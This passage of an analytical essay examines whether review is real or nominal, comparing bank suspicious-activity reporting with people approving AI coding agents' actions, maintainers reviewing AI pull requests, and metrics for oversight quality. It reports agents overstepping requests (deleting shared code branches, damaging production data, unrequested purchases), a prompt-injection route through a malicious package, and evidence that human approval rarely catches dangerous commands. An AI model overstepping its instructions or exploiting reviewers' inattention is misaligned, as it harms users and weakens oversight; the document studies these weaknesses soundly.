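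FinCEN's most impressive figure is that 88.6% of the cases IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025 "had one or more BSA filings associated with the primary subject". BSA filings include every type of report the Bank Secrecy Act requires, including CTRs. A restaurant owner who deposits a busy weekend's takings can generate a CTR without doing anything suspicious, and institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs that year. The 88.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar business owners who are not under investigation also have a filing.

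The wording also doesn't establish that the filing came first or that it helped. A bank that receives a subpoena about a customer may look at the account and file a SAR as a result.

FinCEN adds that IRS-CI cases with filings had a conviction rate of 98% over three years. IRS-CI's overall rate in fiscal 2025 was 89%, according to its *IRS-CI Annual Report 2025*. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the agency calculates the two rates than from any effect of filings on convictions. If nearly nine in ten cases have a filing and 98% of those end in conviction, fewer than one in five of the other cases would have to end in conviction for the overall rate to be 89%.

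Across the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists, the share of active investigations with links to a SAR or CTR ranged from 15% (international terrorism) to 48% (organized crime and drugs). The SARs that named subjects of those programs in fiscal 2025 add up to about 20,100, or 0.4% of the 4.8 million that institutions filed. An FBI agent can therefore find the reports useful in a large share of cases even though nearly all SARs are unrelated to any FBI case in these programs.

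FinCEN also surveyed people who use its search tool, and about 1,400 responded. Of the respondents who search the data, 91% found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns in a footnote that the response rate was below 80%. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) gives response rates of only 2% to 10% for the surveys from 2018 to 2022 and criticizes FinCEN for not checking whether those who answered differed from those who didn't. If only 10% of users responded and 91% of them found the data valuable, the share among all users could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

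GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) provides better survey evidence, from a sample of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72% had used the reports between 2015 and 2018, with a margin of error of no more than three percentage points. The survey can't show what share of the reports respondents needed.

### How many cases begin with a report

IRS-CI is one of the few agencies that record whether a report started a case. It opened 2,792 investigations in fiscal 2025, about half for tax crimes and half for other offences such as money laundering. Of these investigations, 11.7% began with a BSA filing, and 89.3% of that group began with a SAR. The table applies these percentages to the total.

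| IRS-CI investigations opened in fiscal 2025 | Share of all | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject had at least one filing | 88.6% | 2,474 |
| Began with a filing of any kind | 11.7% | 327 |
| Began with a SAR | 10.4% | 292 |
| Began with a CTR | 1.1% | 30 |

Filings of all types initiated 11.7% of the investigations, and CTRs accounted for 9.2% of that 11.7%. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, wrongly states that SARs initiated 11.7% of the investigations and CTRs 9.2%. The 275 in the title is based on an estimate of 2,631 total investigations, made before the actual total was available. It also appears to count only investigations that began with a SAR, although the post presents it as the number that began with any report.

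The yield is still low after these corrections. Dividing 4.8 million SARs by 292 gives one IRS-CI case for about every 16,400 SARs. Guy Ficco, the head of IRS-CI, said in IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026) that the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". But by his agency's count, about one case in nine started with a filing.

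But the estimate leaves out a lot. It covers only one agency, IRS-CI, which has about 2,000 special agents. The review teams that read new SARs for leads pass some of them to other agencies, whose cases IRS-CI doesn't count. Several SARs can lead to one investigation, and some of the cases opened in 2025 probably began with SARs from earlier years. The estimate also doesn't count a SAR that turned up a second bank account in a case that began with an informant.

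IRS-CI's size also limits how many SARs can lead to investigations. Even if all 2,792 of its investigations had begun with a SAR, that would have been only one investigation for every 1,700 SARs. Better reports could help the agency choose its cases, but it could not open many more without more agents.

### A lead to read now or a record to search later

Much of the dispute comes from treating two uses of a report as one. Investigators can use a SAR as a *lead* to a crime they don't know about, or as a *record* that stays in a database until someone searches for a name, address or account number it contains.

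A lead is useful only if somebody reads it, and usually only if they read it soon. A SAR about an ongoing fraud against pensioners can't help them until someone reads it. If law enforcement reads only a small share of SARs as they arrive, most fail as leads, and extra filings make the good ones harder to find. A former IRS-CI agent describes this problem in Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*. In a training exercise in about 2005, a prompt and well-documented SAR opened the case, but many of the SARs the agent saw in the field were based largely on cash activity and dollar thresholds.

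A set of records can be useful even if people look up only a small share of them, as with a phone book. Anthony recounts that William Fox, the former FinCEN director, was delighted to learn that the FBI used the data, and then heard that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony concludes that the database was about as useful as a phone book.

The CTR logs show that agencies use the reports in this way. In fiscal 2023 they accessed 2.3% of all the CTRs from the previous ten years, but 52.4% of those that named more than 50 parties. GAO explains that a report with more names matches more searches. Some officials complained that these long reports are hard to interpret and produce false matches, so needless entries cause problems in a searchable database too.

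Whether a rarely used record is worth keeping depends largely on what it costs to create. GAO puts the average cost of a CTR at about $3.40, based on FinCEN's estimates. If agencies access 5.4% of CTRs, that comes to $63 for each one accessed. Some bank and credit union representatives put the cost as high as $81 per report, which would raise the figure to $1,500. A SAR costs about $100 or $1,070 in staff time, depending on whose estimate of the hours is used. At the banks' follow-up rate of 4%, that comes to $2,500 or about $27,000 for each SAR that leads to an inquiry. Most of that money pays for people to investigate the customer and explain their suspicions, and an agent who only wants an address doesn't need the explanation.

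To be useful, a report also has to contain something investigators could not easily get elsewhere. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access to the database, an estimated 91% said currency transaction reports (CTRs) were important to their investigations or prosecutions. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. No comparable survey covers how agencies would manage without SARs.

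Anthony's main objection is legal. He argues that if most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime, the government could get the same information with a warrant and does not need to collect it on everyone in advance. But investigators would have to know which bank to ask. About three-quarters of the agencies in GAO's survey considered it very important that CTRs gave them account information they could not find elsewhere. Agencies can also have FinCEN ask institutions whether they hold accounts for a suspect, but only a quarter thought this would be as efficient as using CTRs.

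Some of the benefit does not appear in counts of searches or cases. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals change their behaviour to avoid CTRs, often in ways that make them easier to catch. When a launderer splits a deposit to avoid a CTR, the filing requirement has produced evidence even though there is no CTR to read.

When an AI agent asks for approval, the prompt is useful only if the person reads it before the agent acts. A log of the agent's actions can still show what went wrong even if nobody reads it for months. A complete log therefore cannot replace review when the harm is irreversible, but it is still worth keeping if people rarely read it.

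### Why filers rarely learn what helped

According to the American Bankers Association, a bank that files a SAR usually gets no further word about it. Bankers have complained about this for years. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* reported in 2019 that FinCEN had begun giving some feedback to individual institutions in 2017, but irregularly and to relatively few of them.

Congress tried to fix this in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The law requires FinCEN to tell each institution periodically, as far as practicable, which of its SARs proved useful. It also requires the Justice Department to give the Treasury annual statistics on how often SARs contribute to arrests, convictions and other results. The department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the required statistics on results because the agencies it asked did not supply them.

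GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains why they had so little to offer:

- Investigators may read more than 100 reports for one case, with one leading to the next, and only some of them help. Their case files don't record which report led to which piece of evidence.
- No law or regulation defines what it means to "use" a report. One agency might count a search that confirms an address, and another only a report that starts a case.
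- SARs are confidential, so prosecutors commonly don't cite them in court filings. Grand jury secrecy further limits what agencies can track.

Justice Department officials said that linking reports to results would be prohibitively expensive with their current systems. The size of some cases makes this believable. The 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards in fiscal 2025 involved 16,172 reports, an average of 437 each. FinCEN has sent letters to institutions whose reports contributed to nominated cases. A bank that receives one learns that it helped in one success, but not which reporting habits to drop.

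FinCEN planned a new office to give individual institutions more feedback, but in August 2022 the office had no additional funding or new staff. GAO still marked its recommendation on such feedback as implemented, because it had asked FinCEN only to review the options. GAO's later recommendation that FinCEN set goals and measures for the usefulness of CTRs was still open in 2025.

IRS-CI has gone further than most agencies. In March 2025 it announced CI-FIRST, a program that tells financial institutions which kinds of reporting help its investigators. More than a dozen global institutions attended the first executive forum that August. Such general advice could help banks write better SARs even if nobody can track what happens to each one.

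According to Court, bank examiners also "are not permitted to know how SARs are ultimately used". He described a bank that law enforcement had commended while examiners criticized its paperwork on the same activity. Court was arguing for lighter supervision and did not name the bank, but examiners who can't see how reports are used have little to judge besides paperwork and the number of reports. Baer made the same complaint to the Senate in 2018 (*Testimony of Greg Baer*).

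### What analysts and detectors cannot learn

Without feedback, a bank has to treat its own decisions as correct. An analyst learns whether the senior reviewer agreed, and over time gets better at predicting the reviewer's decisions, which is useful only to the extent that those decisions are right.

A detector that learns from past cases has the same problem. In the invented example, before the bank began filing defensively, it sent about 3,020 SARs, of which 2,520 concerned real crime. Suppose the bank trains a new detector on its records from that period, treating the account-months it reported on as criminal and the rest as harmless. The training data then labels 2,480 of the 5,000 criminal account-months as harmless. The original detector missed 1,000 of these, the analysts closed 1,200, and the senior reviewers declined to report 280. The new detector would learn to overlook similar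 crimes, and the bank would see the detector's close agreement with past decisions as a sign of accuracy.

Replies from law enforcement would correct little of this. If investigators followed up on 4% of the SARs, the bank would hear back about 121 of them. It could not treat the other 2,900 as mistakes, since investigators might have read some without contacting the bank and might need others in five years.

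Even with a verdict on every SAR, the bank would learn nothing about the 2,480 criminal account-months it never reported. It would find out which 500 SARs were about harmless customers, so it could learn to file fewer like them. A bank that receives feedback only on what it files learns mainly to be more selective about filing, and its results would look better each year even if it was missing more crime.

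Follow-up is also a risky target. Investigators are most likely to call about people they already suspect, so a bank that wanted more calls could focus its reports on customers who had been the subject of a subpoena. Its follow-up rate would rise, but investigators would be less likely to learn from its reports about crimes they hadn't noticed.

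## What happens when people approve AI agents' actions one by one

A coding agent writes and tests software by reading files, changing them and running commands on its user's computer. A language model proposes an action, the program around the model carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. An approval prompt pauses this loop before an action runs, until the user answers. The most detailed evidence on how people answer comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which has published usage data and an experiment.

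### What an approval prompt shows

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files, but reads and searches files without asking. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four possible answers: yes, yes to this and all similar commands from now on, yes and switch to "auto mode", or no. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the actions in the user's place.

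An approval prompt appears because of the kind of action the agent is about to take, whether or not anything about it looks suspicious. In the invented bank, activity that sets off an alert has 80 times the average odds of being criminal. A prompt that appears for nearly every command is much weaker evidence of harm, so the user has to do the sorting that the bank's detector does before an analyst sees anything.

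Many prompts also give the user little information about the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a one-line raw command, while prompts for file edits can show every changed line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

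The same paper examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with a few cases in both groups. People report failures and not prompts that worked, so these counts can't show how often review prevents harm.

Users can avoid prompts by choosing "don't ask again", which creates a rule that allows similar commands, or by writing such rules themselves. A rule can permit much more than it seems to. If it allows all Python commands, the agent can run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Users can also start Claude Code in a mode that bypasses nearly all prompts, although Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that rules forbidding an action still apply in that mode and that a few kinds of action still need approval.

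### How often people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% by August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When the agent presented a plan for approval before starting a task, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions.

Many other actions never produced a prompt, because users had switched the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules, like the one for Python, that allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean that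 almost everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one, or shares of the rule-writers, which would mean that about a quarter of all users have such a rule. 62% of users had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

Careful review and reflexive approval could both produce the 97% approval rate, though the company thinks it suggests that many users approve by reflex. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A careful user who refuses those 10, plus 20 harmless actions they want done differently, approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will probably stop none of the dangerous ones.

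The 39% is better grounds for suspicion, because users do refuse the agent when they disagree with it. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent has not started. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% of 203 developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because of a risky or destructive command. Users can spot the first two problems in a plan, so they would likely reject plans more often even if they read every prompt.

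The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users who silence routine prompts should be left with a larger share of unusual ones, which would lower the approval rate. The rise may therefore mean that users increasingly approve out of habit, but agents may also have begun to propose fewer bad actions, or the company may have changed how it counted.

An Anthropic study of millions of interactions, summarized in dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work well when an agent drifts from the task over several minutes, but interrupting comes too late when a single command deletes a database.

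Developers' accounts suggest that habit is at least part of the explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

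In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high among those who carefully checked the agent's finished code (61%) as among the rest (67%). A developer may therefore inspect the finished code but pay little attention to what the agent did while producing it, such as reading a file of passwords, which leaves no trace in the code.

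Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say they approved actions without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data were self-reported by volunteers, and people who follow the risks may also be more candid about their habits. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that users would read prompts more closely if they knew more about the dangers.

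### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which prompts are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

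The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points). They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

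In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully. If the testers were at all like them, many people who believed they were reading carefully approved the dangerous command.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. As a rough guide, if they refused 3% of harmless commands, the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with 2.17 for the analysts in the invented bank. After 50 prompts, they would refuse 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, so their sensitivity would be about 0.2 and review would be close to nominal.

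The automated check needs the same scrutiny. In March, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's employees. If the August version was similar, it did not achieve its high catch rate by blocking actions indiscriminately.

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic published the experiment in an announcement defending a product change. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October the company said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic therefore stood to benefit if human reviewers did poorly, and it did not publish the details an outsider would need to check the result, such as the list of planted commands.

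Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The automated check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. The August result doesn't contradict Anthropic's earlier assessment, because it describes average testers rather than careful ones. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers rely on).

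The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do lasting damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier than real review.

Real mistakes are often harder to recognize from the command alone. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent began deleting the copies on a shared server. The command was ordinary, and it was dangerous only because the user may have meant the copies on their own machine. Users know what they meant, which an automated check has to infer. Testers had no chance to use that advantage, because they were working on someone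 else's project and faced a command that would be dangerous for anyone.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures only the group's average detection rate. Every tester may have had about a 14% chance of noticing the command, or 14% of them may have read every prompt while the others read none. A company that wanted better review would change the task in the first case and choose different reviewers in the second.

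The decline within sessions is the least certain result. If the rates for sessions of medium length were between 17% and 5%, then given the overall average of 13.6%, at most about 300 testers, and possibly far fewer, saw the planted dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. If there were 300, about 15 refused it. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, or had tasks with more routine commands. The decline fits laboratory findings on attention, but to show that the earlier prompts caused it, the researchers would have had to randomize when each tester saw the command. The announcement does not say whether they did.

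The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison worries more about *prompt injection*, where attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have blocked such attacks. An attacker could publish a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. Neither a person nor a model would see much wrong with that command. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that a mistaken approval does less damage.

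### An experiment in which people did better

Results were much better in an experiment independent of Anthropic, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

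| | Coding testers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed every prompt | 1,053 | 34 |
| Bad actions | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
| What made them bad | Clearly dangerous command | Went beyond the request |
| Bad actions refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Harmless actions refused | Not reported | 5.9% |

The two results are compatible because the tasks differed in almost every way. Bad actions were common in Yan's experiment, and people search more carefully for things they expect to find. Its prompts also described each action in plain language, and the participants' only job was supervising, which took less than two and a half minutes in total. Neither study alone is a good guide to approval prompts in general.

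Participants also judged some actions much more strictly than others. They allowed 88% of the unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. Some participants may have noticed that nobody had asked for the call and decided it was harmless. The group refused 68% of the unrequested actions other than the airport call.

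Showing people fewer prompts did not improve their answers. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, leaving 10 prompts, 7 of them for unrequested actions. These participants allowed 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each and allowed 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them.

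Yan takes this as a sign that people like to keep the option to decide but don't necessarily use it to say no. Writing the rules may also have made them feel that the assistant was already under control. The size of the difference is uncertain because the groups were small and the third group's own rules affected which actions it saw. But a short queue with many bad items evidently doesn't guarantee careful review.

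### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. In May and June 2026 it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

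Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can mislead if the safety systems flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. The systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of which did. The shares would match the reported 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had allowed more harm. The announcement doesn't give the number of flagged or unflagged sessions, so readers can't rule this out.

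Users also chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for risky work, in which case manual sessions would contain more harm even if the review was good. The opposite bias is also possible, because auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which creates more opportunities for damage. Manually approved sessions can also include commands that a broad rule let through without a prompt, so some of the harm may have come from actions that nobody reviewed. That would be an argument against broad rules more than against human judgment.

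The field data therefore adds less evidence than the experiment. It fits the view that typical manual approval is weak, but it cannot show how much harm would have occurred if the same users had done the same work in the other mode.

### How supervising an agent wears people down

Unlike a bank analyst, whose job is to review alerts, the user of a coding agent is trying to get something else done, and each approval prompt interrupts that work. Mitchell and colleagues see this double role as one reason oversight of agents deteriorates. To judge a single command well, the user has to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee the consequences.

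They also apply an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. A developer who has let an agent write most of a program will know less about the program when deciding whether to let the agent change the program's database.

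Approval can also affect the agent. A tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. Developers may count that approval as a success when they train or evaluate an agent. If training rewards such plans, later agents will produce more of them, which makes it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a working product, but the first step is plausible given how often users approve.

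The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. It replies that users can evaluate a search result in their own time, while an agent needs their authorization as it acts. The surveys suggest that users do adapt, though partly by reading less.

Adding agents makes the problem worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. The arithmetic is the same as for a bank's queue. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action. If an agent really did ask for approval every 10 seconds, as the interviewee complained, a user working at that speed would be busy 80% of the time. A second agent asking as often would produce more prompts than the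 user could answer.

### Reviewers of other people's AI-written code

Open source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes. An outsider submits a change as a *pull request*, which a maintainer reads and either merges into the project or closes. AI agents now write many of these pull requests, so researchers have a public record of how people review agents' work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient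 overall.

Approvals may have risen because the agents improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers also take the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection, but better code would need fewer comments too. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in four measures of how informative the comments were. The evidence shows that people approve more as they get used to agents, but it doesn't establish that the additional approvals are mistakes.

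Since then, the volume has grown. Apache DataFusion, a widely used database engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* by Lamb (2026), one of the project's maintainers. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, another maintainer, Neil (2026), reports far more warnings of security vulnerabilities than ever before, often with an AI-written fix attached. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

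The cause is that a short instruction to an agent now produces a change that takes much longer to read than to request. Writing a pull request used to take enough work to discourage people who did not care about the project, which Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls a "natural gating mechanism". Lamb used to take the effort behind a submission as evidence of commitment and respond with an equally serious review. Once the volume exceeded what the maintainers could handle, Lamb found this impossible to continue and "deeply demotivating".

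Overloaded maintainers tend to reject AI submissions, unlike users of coding agents, who tend to approve the agents' actions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Maintainers rarely merged them, typically closed them within three days and mostly gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from concrete ones, such as a failed build, to vague ones, such as "looks AI to me". The study covers only pull requests that maintainers had already labelled as poor, so it can't show how many good changes they turned away.

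Users approve an agent's actions to avoid delaying their own work. A software maintainer has more reason to refuse a stranger's pull request, because closing it saves an hour and merging a bad change may lead to years of repairs.

Maintainers have also begun to choose what to read based on who sent it. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb intends to concentrate on people who use the software, and DataFusion has limited how many pull requests one person may have open. The code-hosting site GitHub now lets projects accept changes only from established collaborators, and the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, have stopped paying outsiders for vulnerability reports.

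These limits shorten the queue without requiring faster review, but they work only if the sender is a good guide to the risk. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points to the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two attacks that spread malicious code through open source software. In both, the malicious versions came from accounts that the projects already trusted, so a rule against strangers would not have stopped either attack.

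## How to tell when review has become nominal

The number of alerts that reviewers close or escalate can't show whether their review is nominal, because random guessing can produce the same number as good judgment. A test has to compare what reviewers do with bad items and what they do with harmless ones. The simplest measure is

informativeness = catch rate − false-alarm rate.

A reviewer's informativeness is the share of bad items they stop minus the share of harmless items they stop, counting only items that reach them. Someone who stops items at random with probability p stops, on average, the same share of both, so their informativeness is zero. This includes a reviewer who approves everything (p = 0) or escalates everything (p = 1). Statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to rate medical tests.

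| Reviewers at the invented bank | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Informativeness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Escalate 7.5% at random | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0 |
| Escalate every alert | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Competent analysts | 70% | 5% | 65 |
| Same ability, blamed for misses | 99.9% | 82% | 18 |
| Same ability, blamed for delay | 5% | 0.007% | 5 |

The last three groups are equally good at telling true alerts from harmless ones. Sensitivity (d′) measures this ability, and informativeness measures how much their decisions reflect it. A manager should still look at both rates as well as the difference, because analysts who fear delay score only 5 even though almost every alert they escalate is true.

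Informativeness, unlike yield, doesn't change just because a queue contains more bad items, so a manager can use it to compare teams with different queues. But it doesn't show whether review is worth its cost. At this bank, one percentage point of the catch rate represents 40 criminal account-months, and one point of the false-alarm rate represents about 1,000 needless escalations.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to AI oversight in general, where the overseer has to pick out inaccurate or unfair outputs. In practice, nobody knows which items are bad, so most organizations track something easier to count.

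### Four ways review can fail

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. There are four possibilities, and each needs a different repair.

| Failure | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks at the item | Canaccord's unread trading reports | Logs of which files people opened |
| The reviewer lacks the time, skill or information to judge it | An approval prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py" | Reviewers open known bad items and pass them |
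| The reviewer judges it correctly but can't stop it | TD Bank customers who kept moving money while their accounts awaited closure | Reviewers' recorded opinions differ from what happened next |
| Someone stops it, but nobody learns from it | Banks that never hear which reports helped | The same fault keeps coming back |

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires an effective overseer to have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An analyst who could judge an alert but closes it unread, out of tiredness or to meet a target, lacks either self-control or fitting intentions.

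Formal authority may not be enough for a reviewer to stop an item. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the machine must carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". Debby Day, a former medical director at the health insurer Cigna, described such a penalty in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). She found errors in patients' files, including a newborn's epilepsy evaluation that a nurse had entered under the mother's name. She said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

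Informativeness doesn't measure whether anything is learned from a review, so a reviewer who catches the same fault 500 times gets a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that evaluates applicants from transcripts and makes more transcription errors for some people than for others. A reviewer who notices can assess that applicant independently, but the next similar applicant will have the same problem. In the paper's design, reviewers therefore report such problems to a second group, which can warn other reviewers or switch the evaluation off.

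### Time per item and backlog

Time per item can show that reviewers had too little time to review an alert, but not whether they reviewed it well. Reviews do tend to get worse as that time shrinks. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours per application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

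Average review time can look adequate even when most alerts get only seconds of attention. An analyst who closes 90 alerts in 10 seconds each and spends more than three hours on each of 10 others averages 20 minutes per alert, but the median is 10 seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, recommends tracking the median instead and allowing more time than a competent reviewer needs. Reviewers who know they are being timed can still inflate the median by leaving alerts open while they do something else.

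A growing backlog shows that reviewers can't keep up, but a shrinking one may mean either that they have caught up or that they have started closing alerts unread, as Wachovia's unit did. The hours needed for review are a better guide. Naito's condition for real review is that the number of items multiplied by the time each requires must not exceed the reviewers' available time. By that standard, the invented bank's 10 analysts can properly review only 43% of the alerts. A manager can still inflate this figure by assuming that each alert takes less time.

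Review can still be useful when reviewers persistently have more work than they can handle. If the 10 analysts read the highest-scoring alerts and leave the rest, they still catch many criminals. Naito argues that review becomes nominal once the work persistently exceeds capacity, but this is too strong as a general rule, and Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. Overload is a reason to test reviewers, who may turn out to be coping by reading selectively.

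### Why override rates mislead

A reviewer overrides a machine by deciding against it, for example by refusing an action it proposes. Many organizations can count overrides easily, and a rate near zero looks like a sign of rubber-stamping. If e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of correct ones, then

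override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

The override rate alone can't determine both c, the percentage of wrong decisions the reviewer overrides, and f, the percentage of correct decisions the reviewer overrides. Informativeness is c minus f. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer overrides 50. If the reviewer found every mistake, informativeness is 100 points. A reviewer who picked 50 decisions at random would, on average, find two or three mistakes and score zero. One who overrode 50 correct decisions would score about −5, which is worse than guessing.

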